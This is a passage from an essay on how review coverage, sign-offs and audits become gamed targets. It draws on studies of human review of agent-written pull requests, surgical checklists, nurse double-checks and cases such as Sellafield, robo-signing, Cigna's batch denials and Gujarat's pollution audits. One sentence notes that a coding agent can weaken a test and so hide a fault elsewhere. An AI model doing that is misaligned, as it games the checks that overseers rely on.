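Fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK they had defects more often, although 24 defective components are too few to support a strong conclusion.

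McIntosh and colleagues then examined only the components with full coverage. They measured how many changes had only their author's approval, how many were reviewed faster than 200 lines an hour, and how many drew no comments from other team members. All such changes count fully towards coverage. Components with a high share of undiscussed changes tended to have more defects in all three releases that had enough data. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five additional defects for components where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes.

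The finding about participation has not held up well. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the original data, added data from the Chrome browser, and found that the apparent influence of the review measures depended heavily on which other variables were in the model. Models without review measures fitted as well or better. They also found that undiscussed changes tend to occur in files with many earlier defects, so a lack of discussion may be more a sign of defect-prone files than a cause of new defects. Replacing a coverage target with a comment target is therefore risky, but the reanalysis doesn't support coverage targets either, because the influence of coverage was just as unstable.

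### How people review AI-written code

In public projects, review coverage of agent-written code has risen quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. Independent review grew much less. Over the whole period, half of the agent-written requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of the human-written ones. The median time to merge an agent-written request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, but that figure doesn't distinguish careful reading from waiting in a queue.

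Duma and colleagues found less evidence of review. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, 61% had no recorded review and only 15.9% showed any human participation. This is partly because they count a request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it, since the record doesn't show whether anyone read it. On the payment team's list, the same silent approval would count as a completed review.

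Reviewers may also become less thorough as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes halved, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to longer queues.

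Better code could produce the same pattern. The agents received updates during the study, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues reply that approvals rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. But the two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one person, and reviewers may have learned which tasks agents handle well. Without a measure of code quality, Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the rise in approvals was justified. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the effect persisted after allowing for the size of each change, but it used the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

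Some evidence suggests that reviewers are at least as strict with agents' code as with people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests and merged 54.9% of the accepted ones without revision. It found no significant difference between agent-assisted and human-written requests in how often they needed revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer reading or worse code.

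These studies show that coverage can rise to nearly 90% within months without much growth in independent review. They can't show that coverage targets make review shallow, because none of them measured a detection rate and the public projects they drew on don't usually have to report coverage to an assessor.

Commercial teams, which are more likely to have such targets, report something similar about themselves. In the survey by the engineering publication LeadDev that Kerner describes, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells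 AI code review and benefits if human review looks inadequate. Respondents, however, had some reason to make their own teams look diligent. Only 22% of their organisations track the defects that reach production, so few would notice a problem in the figures.

### Raising coverage without reading more

A team can reach 100% coverage by redefining what needs review. If the payment team declares 400 of its 1,000 changes low-risk and reviews the other 600, it can report full coverage of the changes that require review. That figure is misleading if it leaves the 400 exempt changes out of the total. Exempting changes can still be sensible. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company records which defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review lose the exemption until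 their record improves.

Exemptions from review can also cover the wrong changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. They interpret this as sorting by perceived risk. But an agent that weakens a test can hide a fault elsewhere, so a change to a test may be riskier than it looks.

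Counting AI reviews toward coverage is another way to redefine it. In a sample of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. This gap may partly reflect which requests people choose to review. The quality of the AI feedback is more worrying. The study examined 98 requests that were closed without merging after AI-only review, and in 60% of them, at most 30% of the feedback was useful. The AI tools in the sample are now old for this field, so newer ones may do much better.

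Bundling several changes into one pull request raises coverage because a single approval then counts for all of them. Reviewers with time to open 100 pull requests cover 10% of the payment team's 1,000 changes if each request contains one change, but all of them if the agents put ten changes into each request. Teams may not do this on purpose, because agents readily produce large changes anyway. In the LeadDev survey, 67% of respondents said their pull requests had grown.

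Reviewers can also approve in bulk, clearing 40 waiting requests in a few minutes. McIntosh and colleagues' limit of 200 lines an hour would catch some of this, but they measure review time from when the author submits the change. A request submitted on Friday and approved on Monday after a ten-second glance therefore looks like a careful review.

### How much time each item needs

Even without any of these tricks, a coverage target can help or hurt depending on how reviewers find errors. Suppose a team has 6,000 reviewer minutes for 1,000 items, that errors are spread evenly among them, and that a reviewer who spends t minutes on an item finds an error in it with probability

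d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10).

The first minute of reviewing an item has an almost 10% chance of catching an error, and each further minute catches the same fraction of the errors still left. The early minutes are therefore the most productive, so spreading review time across more items catches more errors. Six minutes on every item catches 45% of all errors. Spending the same total time on only 300 items, at 20 minutes each, catches 86% of the errors in those items but only 26% of the total. A target of full coverage is right in this case.

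If reviewers need ten minutes to work out what an item is supposed to do before they can find any errors in it, the team that reviews every item for six minutes catches none. The team that reviews 30% of the items (300) for 20 minutes each still catches 19% of all errors.

| Minutes needed to understand an item | Errors caught at 6 minutes on all 1,000 | Errors caught at 20 minutes on 300 |
|---|---|---|
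| 0 | 45% | 26% |
| 3.2 | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 0% | 19% |

The two plans break even when understanding a change takes a little over three minutes. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic to assume that reviewers need some fixed amount of time to understand code somebody else wrote, and the LeadDev respondents who grasp the intent but not the details may be stopping before they have spent that time. As a rough check, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour can cover 20 lines in six minutes, so the full-coverage plan would work only if a typical change were very short.

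If a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand each item, the most productive time per item is about 21.5 minutes. The team's 6,000 minutes would then cover about 280 items. Reviewing all 1,000 that thoroughly would take about 21,500 minutes, more than three and a half times what the team has.

The case for reviewing fewer items is stronger if reviewers can tell which ones are risky. Even if reviewers need no time to understand an item, spending 20 minutes on each of 300 items catches more errors than spending six minutes on every item, provided those 300 contain more than 52% of the errors. Identifying the risky items may be hard, since 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

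The model fits permission prompts less well. Reading a command takes seconds, but Anthropic's testers still approved most of the dangerous ones, because these almost never appeared and it was hard to stay alert for them. More time per prompt would probably not have helped much.

The payment team has chosen manual review, so its standard doesn't let it skip 700 changes. But it could reduce the time needed to understand the changes by grouping related ones. Suppose it sorts the 1,000 changes into 200 groups of five, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand each group. With 30 minutes per group, the reviewer has four minutes left for each change, which catches 33% of all errors at full coverage. Coverage would also be 100% if the team bundled unrelated changes, but the team would lose this advantage because the reviewer would have to understand each one separately.

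## Sign-offs given without the check

Sign-offs might be harder to corrupt than coverage figures, because somebody who signs a false statement about a check can lose a job or a licence. Testing this requires an account of what happened that is independent of the person who signed. Software teams rarely have one, but researchers have watched and filmed surgical teams at work and compared what they saw with what the staff recorded.

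### Surgical checklists in the records and on video

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team pauses three times (before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room) to confirm points aloud, such as the patient's identity, known allergies and expected blood loss. Somebody ticks the items off, and hospitals use the ticks to report compliance.

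*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports that compliance with the checklist at one Adelaide hospital was 100% according to patients' notes but 3.5% according to observers in the operating rooms. The size of such a gap depends a good deal on how compliance is scored. A team that covers 27 of 28 items scores 96% if the score is the share of items covered, but 0% if only a complete checklist counts.

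Item-by-item comparisons give a less extreme picture. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the electronic records of the same operations. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the items on average. On the video it was 47%. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud during the right pause, and this rule matters more for some items than for others:

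| Item | Operations in which staff recorded it | Operations in which somebody said it at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (first pause) | 39 | 45 |
| Pulse oximeter working | 36 | 1 |
| Anaesthesia machine and drugs checked | 31 | 1 |
| Team members introduced | 43 | 3 |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted | 42 | 15 |

Staff had in fact checked the oximeter and the anaesthesia machine, but not aloud. They had also counted the sponges in every operation, though often too early for the count to be reliable at closure. Ticks for these items are misleading about whether the team paused, but the work was done. Introductions and the final pause can't be done silently, so a tick for either is false if nobody spoke. Nine of the 45 operations had no final pause at the required time, yet staff recorded one in 42 operations, so at least six of those entries were false. Staff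 also failed to record some checks they had done. They confirmed every patient's identity but recorded it for only 39.

The circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, does all the ticking in this department, including for checks that belong to the anaesthetist or the surgeon. The person who vouched for a check was therefore often not the one who should have done it. In 31 of the records, the nurse had ticked nearly every item of the first pause. In the other 14, a whole group of items, mostly about anaesthesia, was blank or almost blank. This pattern suggests that nurses ticked or skipped items in blocks.

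One operating room is a small sample, but other studies have found similar gaps. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, studied the pause before incision in 212 blood-vessel procedures. They found that 95.5% of checklist items were reported as done and only 46.8% were observed. Both this study and the Danish one used recordings from the OR Black Box, whose manufacturer has a commercial interest in showing that records are unreliable. But *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) found a similar gap using human observers, across 294 operations in five British hospitals. Administrative audits put checklist use at 95%, but teams communicated all the required information in only 55% of cases.

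### Which items teams skip, and why

Staff who tick an item without covering it may still care about safety. In Colorado, more than 90% of hospitals responding to a survey said they used the surgical safety checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), operating-room staff at ten hospitals there discreetly observed their colleagues during 854 operations. Teams verified the patient and the procedure at least 95% of the time, but they introduced themselves in only 30% of operations, discussed expected blood loss in 19% and discussed the length of the operation in 16%. Observers thought the team was "just going through the motions" in only 4%.

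The skipped items seem to be those that experienced people would consider pointless on an ordinary day. Biffl and colleagues suggest that teams who regularly work together may see no need for introductions, that blood loss may seem irrelevant to a hernia repair, and that an anaesthetist may have just seen the patient in the holding area. They respond that the checklist is meant to make speaking up a habit, even on days when nothing seems wrong. That may be true, but a nurse in a routine operation still has to decide whether to tick the box. The WHO version allows "not applicable" for a few items, such as marking the site. For most others, the nurse can only tick the item or leave a blank that a manager will read as a failure.

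In the study by Rennie and colleagues, more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause or to complete it thoroughly. *Improving the quality of administration of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2018), a study of New Zealand hospitals, found that senior staff were important in setting the tone. It also found that operating-room staff could reliably tell a good performance of the checklist from a poor one, but rated their own more generously than outside observers did. A hospital that relies on self-assessment can therefore get inflated ratings even if everyone answers honestly.

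The Adelaide hospital did raise real compliance. Brown and colleagues describe a campaign with five rounds of direct observation, during which observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. The hospital replaced the paper checklist with a reusable laminated one, trained staff from all the professions involved, coached individuals and changed its approach in response to complaints and suggestions. The project had no comparison group, and some of the rise may have come from staff knowing that observers were around. The notes could not have shown any improvement, because recorded compliance had started at 100%.

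### Whether the checklist saves lives

The best-known evidence that the checklist items matter comes from WHO's own pilot in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

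Ontario then made the checklist mandatory, and in 2014 the surgeon David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals there. Nearly all the hospitals reported compliance of 99 or 100%. The death rate went from 0.71% in the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist to 0.65% in the three months after, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The study covered more than 200,000 operations, so it would almost certainly have detected a fall in deaths as large as the pilot's.

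Møller and colleagues summarise the response from the checklist's defenders, who said that the Ontario study had tested a mandate to use it. They said that hospitals had received educational material but no formal training, that most had used the WHO form without adapting it, and that the compliance figures were self-reported. In the pilot, by contrast, a local investigator led the work at each site and learned beforehand where that hospital's practice was weak, and full-time data collectors followed the patients.

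The pilot had no control group, and Biffl and colleagues point out that five of its eight hospitals had no significant improvement in the measured outcomes. They think the improvements in the favourable studies are just as likely to have come from staff being watched, or from some other unmeasured factor, as from the checklist. In the pilot's hospitals in rich countries, which are more like Ontario's, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% was not statistically significant.

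Comparing patients whose teams did and did not complete the form does not solve this problem. A Dutch study that Biffl and colleagues cite found poorer compliance in emergencies and with sicker patients, who are more likely to die regardless of the checklist.

In the pilot, Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including antibiotics at the right time and a sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% before the checklist to 56.7% afterwards. The pilot's famous results therefore came from hospitals far from full compliance, while the hospitals that reported almost perfect compliance had no measurable benefit. The two studies measured different things in different places, so this contrast can't settle whether the checklist works, but it does make 99% on a compliance report look like very weak evidence of safer surgery.

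### When two nurses check the same dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The second nurse is meant to catch what the first one missed, which works best if they check independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital.

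The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses did one for 93.5% of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the rest, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by announcing the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. Westbrook and colleagues call these checks "primed".

Where double-checking was mandatory, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Where it was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check, which was significant. This is weak evidence that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones don't, because the two estimates overlap so much that the difference could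 be chance, and nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful in general. The mandatory group also contained few doses without a complete double-check to compare against. There is firmer evidence that the checks were almost never independent, which the hospital's policy was meant to ensure.

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which double-checking cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. If both figures applied to one hospital, preventing one error would take around 125 hours of checking. This estimate is rough because the studies counted errors differently, but it helps explain why a busy nurse might hurry. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads,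 the lack of a second nurse and a low perceived need for the check among the main barriers.

A check can also fail when both nurses take part. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check could have stopped 29 earlier errors, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the mistake. A record of those 14 checks would have been accurate, but useless as evidence that the step was done correctly. Resuscitation is about the hardest setting for careful checking, so this result is weak evidence about quiet wards.

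### Why a second signature can weaken the first

The payment team's standard requires both a reviewer and a manager to sign. Suppose each finds 70% of errors alone. If they work independently and as carefully as they would alone, together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. Priming reduces this because the manager tends to miss what the reviewer missed. In the extreme case, the manager finds only errors the reviewer has already found, and the pair catches 70%, the same as the reviewer alone.

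Reliance can do worse than that. Each signer knows about the other, so each has less reason to look hard. A small model shows how far this can go. Let each signer choose a detection rate d, at a personal cost of ½kd², and let V be the value each places on an error being caught, no matter by whom. A signer working alone maximises

V × d − ½kd²,

which gives d = V/k. Call this r. With two signers, the first one's effort matters only for errors that the second would miss, so the best choice becomes d₁ = r(1 − d₂). The same holds for the second signer, and both end up at

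d = r / (1 + r).

| One signer alone finds | Each of two signers finds | The two together find |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 41% |
| 62% | 38% | 62% |
| 70% | 41% | 65% |
| 90% | 47% | 72% |

A second signature improves detection in a lax process but lowers it when the detection rate is already above about 62%. The payment team detects 70%, so adding the manager would lower detection to 65% while doubling the number of signatures on file.

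The model is greatly simplified and assumes that signers care only about whether the error gets through. If each signer expected to be held personally responsible for every error they passed, neither would have a reason to reduce their effort, and the pair would return to 91%. The evidence for reduced effort is also thinner than the evidence for priming. Researchers often object that double-checking diffuses responsibility, but the Westbrook study measured how nurses shared information, not how hard they tried.

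The order of sign-offs also matters, because a manager who sees the reviewer's signature has some grounds for relaxing. If 5% of changes contain an error and the reviewer finds 70% of these, only about 1.6% of the changes that reach the manager are faulty. If the reviewer is skimming, which may happen because a manager will look at everything anyway, and finds 20%, the figure is 4%. The signature looks the same in both cases, so a manager who assumes the reviewer was careful will underestimate the remaining errors by more than half.

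### Copied measurements at Sellafield

A false sign-off can be fraud, where the signer knows the statement is untrue and wants someone to rely on it. It can also come from haste, or from an honest belief that the check was unnecessary. These causes often occur together and can't be identified from the signature, but they call for different responses. Prosecution may deter a fraudster, but it won't give an overworked reviewer more time. Someone who thinks a check is pointless needs either evidence that it catches errors or permission to stop doing it.

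British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), a state-owned company, made nuclear fuel at Sellafield in north-west England for the Japanese utility Kansai Electric. The fuel was MOX, a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides pressed into small pellets. A laser automatically measured the diameter of every pellet. As a secondary check for the customer, workers also had to remeasure a sample of about 200 pellets from each lot by hand and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

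Workers copied the results for some lots from an earlier lot. In August 1999 a member of BNFL's quality control staff noticed that data from different lots were suspiciously similar. The story reached the press in September. BNFL first assured Kansai that fuel already shipped to Japan was not affected, but in December it had to admit that some of it was.

In February 2000, Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate published an investigation that traced falsification back to 1996 and put much of the blame on management for supervising the work poorly. The inspectors could not establish a motive, but thought the tedious job and awkwardly designed workplace had contributed. They concluded the fuel was safe to use because the automatic measurements were sound. BNFL dismissed several workers, its chief executive resigned, and the company agreed to pay compensation and take the fuel back.

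The workers knew that their entries were false, so this was ordinary fraud. They may also have thought that measuring the pellets a second time was a waste of effort, and they were not obviously wrong as far as fuel safety was concerned. But Kansai had been promised a second measurement so that it would not have to rely on the first alone. The case came to light because workers had to record numbers for the second check, and the copied numbers showed up as repeats. If workers had only had to sign that they had measured the sample, the quality control staff would have had no numbers to compare.

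### Ten thousand affidavits a month

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. Lenders usually supported their case with an affidavit, in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the debt and signed in front of a notary. After the housing market collapsed, the number of foreclosures overwhelmed the companies that handled this paperwork.

Jeffrey Stephan, a GMAC Mortgage employee, testified to lawyers for homeowners that he signed up to about 10,000 such documents a month, or roughly one for every minute of a full-time job. He had not checked most of what he swore to, and the notary was not present when he signed. His testimony became widely known in 2010, and newspapers called the practice "robo-signing". GMAC and other large lenders suspended foreclosures while they reviewed their procedures.

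Federal banking regulators examined a sample of about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were generally far behind on their payments and that the lenders usually had the documents they needed to foreclose. They also found cases that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was protected by bankruptcy or by the law on military service. Most of the affidavits were therefore probably right about the debt, even though they falsely stated that the signer had checked it. The purpose of requiring an affidavit was to catch the cases that should not go ahead, but a lender that looked only at how often the debts were real could have concluded that the process was working, much as the payment team might if most of its code were sound.

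In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to settle with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. Unlike Stephan, who signed his own name, staff at DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, signed other people's names. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, admitted to a scheme involving more than a million documents and was sentenced to five years in prison. Newspapers called both practices "robo-signing", but more time per document would have helped only with the kind Stephan described.

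### Backdated reviews at Deloitte Canada

An audit firm has to document who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. The dates matter because an auditor is supposed to finish the necessary checks before giving an opinion on a company's accounts. In September 2021 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 over sign-offs with false dates.

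Deloitte Canada's electronic system took the date of a sign-off from the user's computer. Between 2016 and early 2018, staff who were late changed the clock on their computers, signed, and changed it back. The regulator faulted the firm for quality controls that failed to prevent this. Deloitte Canada settled without admitting or denying the findings. (How regulators inspect audit firms more generally is a subject of its own.)

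Employees falsified the date of their sign-offs, whereas workers at Sellafield invented the result of a check. Some may have read a work paper thoroughly a week late, then backdated the signature to make the file look tidy. An outsider cannot distinguish them from colleagues who first opened the paper after the deadline and signed it without reading it. The automatic timestamp was supposed to be reliable even if employees were dishonest, but it depended on a setting that every employee could change.

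### Denials in batches at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the tests and procedures on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis was not on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test or procedure, the system marked the claim for denial. Insurance rules in many states, and many of Cigna's plans, require that any finding that care was not medically necessary be made by a doctor, so the marked claims went to Cigna's medical directors, who signed the denials.

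In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for common and relatively inexpensive procedures, and that the system matches codes and does not use AI. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so it does not prevent anyone from receiving care. Patients can still end up with the bill. Doctors can't correct the system's mistakes in 1.2 seconds, so their signatures add nothing to the code matching, whether or not it decides these claims correctly.

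Patients filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue. The judge was not persuaded that plans promising a decision by a medical director allowed an algorithm to decide instead. At that stage a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

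This case is the closest of the four to the oversight of AI. Software produced a recommendation, a qualified person accepted it, and the company could point to a doctor's signature on every denial. Individual doctors may have acted in good faith, since their employer had designed a process in which they normally signed fifty denials at once.

### More certifications than time

Hasty sign-offs can result from a lack of time rather than a personal failing. In 2002 Leonard Wong of the US Army War College counted the days of training that the army required of its company commanders, who each lead roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. The requirements came to 297 days a year, but commanders had only 256 days available for training. Even a commander who spent every available day on required training would have been 41 days short. If that commander certified everything, at least about 14% of the required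 days would have been certified without taking place.

Wong and Stephen Gerras returned to the subject in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), for which they asked officers across the army how they coped. Many first insisted that they reported honestly, but later described certifying training that had not happened or entering whatever would get a form accepted. One officer recalled that a squad would pick its most capable soldier to take a compulsory online course nine times on behalf of the others. Officers described this in milder terms than lying, such as "checking the box".

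Wong and Gerras argue that repetition had numbed officers to the ethical side of such reports. Many of the requirements seemed trivial, everybody knew that nobody could meet them all, and the headquarters receiving the reports seemed content with the numbers. An officer who admitted to missing a requirement would stand out among colleagues who all reported 100%. The study is based on conversations, so it can't show how common false reports were, but the shortage of days to meet the requirements can be established without relying on officers' candour.

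Haste and honest belief can also be hard to tell apart. An officer with 256 days for 297 days of required training has to skip some of it, and will sensibly skip what seems least useful. After a few years, the officer may sincerely regard the skipped requirements as unimportant, partly because nothing bad happened when everyone ignored them. This resembles Bentley's finding that people who distort their decisions to suit a measure later change their beliefs about it.

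The army monograph recommends that headquarters impose fewer requirements and that leaders accept truthful reports of incomplete compliance. Accepting such reports, even without cutting requirements, would at least show which requirements people lacked time to meet. In the earlier payment team example, reviewers had time to check only about 280 of 1,000 changes, but a manager who demands 1,000 sign-offs will probably get them all. If reviewers could mark a change as "not reviewed" without being punished, the manager would learn that about 720 changes had not been reviewed and could decide whether to find more reviewers or release the code unchecked and say so.

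## Audits that the audited and the auditor learn to pass

Customers and regulators often trust an audit more than a sign-off because the auditor comes from outside the organisation. But the number of audits passed can also become a target, for both the organisation and the auditor. The organisation can find out what the auditor will examine and prepare those things. The auditor has a reason to report a pass if the organisation chose and pays them.

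The payment team picks its assessor from a list of approved companies and pays for the assessment. It also knows when the assessor will come and which records to have ready, so it can spend the weeks before the visit collecting missing approvals.

### Pollution readings in Gujarat

It is usually hard to tell whether an organisation deserved to pass an audit. Pollution audits are an exception, because a second person can measure the same chimney or drain again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used repeat measurements to test an audit system in Gujarat, India.

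Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

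Duflo and colleagues inferred from the low price of audits that auditors were often skipping measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost an estimated 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the usual rules. The reform had four parts:

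- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

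Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the usual rules, whose auditors did not expect it. The results for all pollutants together were approximately:

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rules | 85% | 56% |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% |

Under the usual rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100% of the permitted level, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit is convenient to invent because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

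Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the reformed system. So the improvement can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14.

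The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

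The plants polluted less under the reform, but the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower than under the usual rules. An official who judged the reform by audits passed would have called it a failure.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the re-checks together because they had too few plants to test each separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that some parts would do little alone. For example, re-checks are a weak threat if plants can still choose auditors known for leniency.

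The study's cost estimates also suggest that the higher fee could not have worked alone. An auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would have spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant, but the fee rose by only 21,000. Switching would therefore have left the auditor about 5,000 rupees worse off per plant, while an auditor who continued to invent readings could have kept the whole increase.

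Accuracy pay started a year later than the rest of the reform, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, which suggests that auditors became more truthful, though something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the jump. The bonus was too small to cover the cost of honest work. An auditor who took every reading kept at most 52,500 − 26,000 = 26,500 rupees, while one who invented them got at least 35,000. If these average costs are about right, auditors must also have cared about something else, such as keeping their licence. The bonus may have worked partly by convincing them that somebody would act on the re-checks.

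The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Factories that pay for their own audits

Gujarat's system was in such poor shape that it may exaggerate the effect of who pays the auditor. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined a more established business, the auditing of working conditions at factories that supply multinational brands. They analysed 16,795 audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries.

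Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, or about 0.6 fewer than the average of 6.5. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself at different times, so the gap is not simply due to better-run factories paying for their own audits. Auditors also reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, which may be because that person had befriended the managers or looked at the same things as last time. Teams with more training found more violations, and all-male teams found fewer than teams that included women.

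These differences are small compared with the misreporting in Gujarat. A large auditing company may have more reputation to lose. The brands also usually decided who would pay, so even an auditor paid by the factory had reason to satisfy the brand. But Short and colleagues had no re-checks to compare the reports with, so their data would not show violations that auditors missed regardless of who paid.

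Such misses can be deadly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows that violated the standard.

### The inspection lists at KPMG

Even an inspector whom the audited organisation neither chose nor pays can be misled if the organisation knows where the inspector will look. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that fined Deloitte Canada, inspects a selection of each large accounting firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until it notifies the firm. Its 2013 inspections of KPMG found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits, and KPMG made better inspection results a priority. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, describes what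 some of the firm's senior staff did next.

In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm and brought the confidential list of audits to be inspected that year. The list came too late to change much, because KPMG had already locked nearly all the relevant files. In March 2016 a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion called another former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the regulator planned to inspect.

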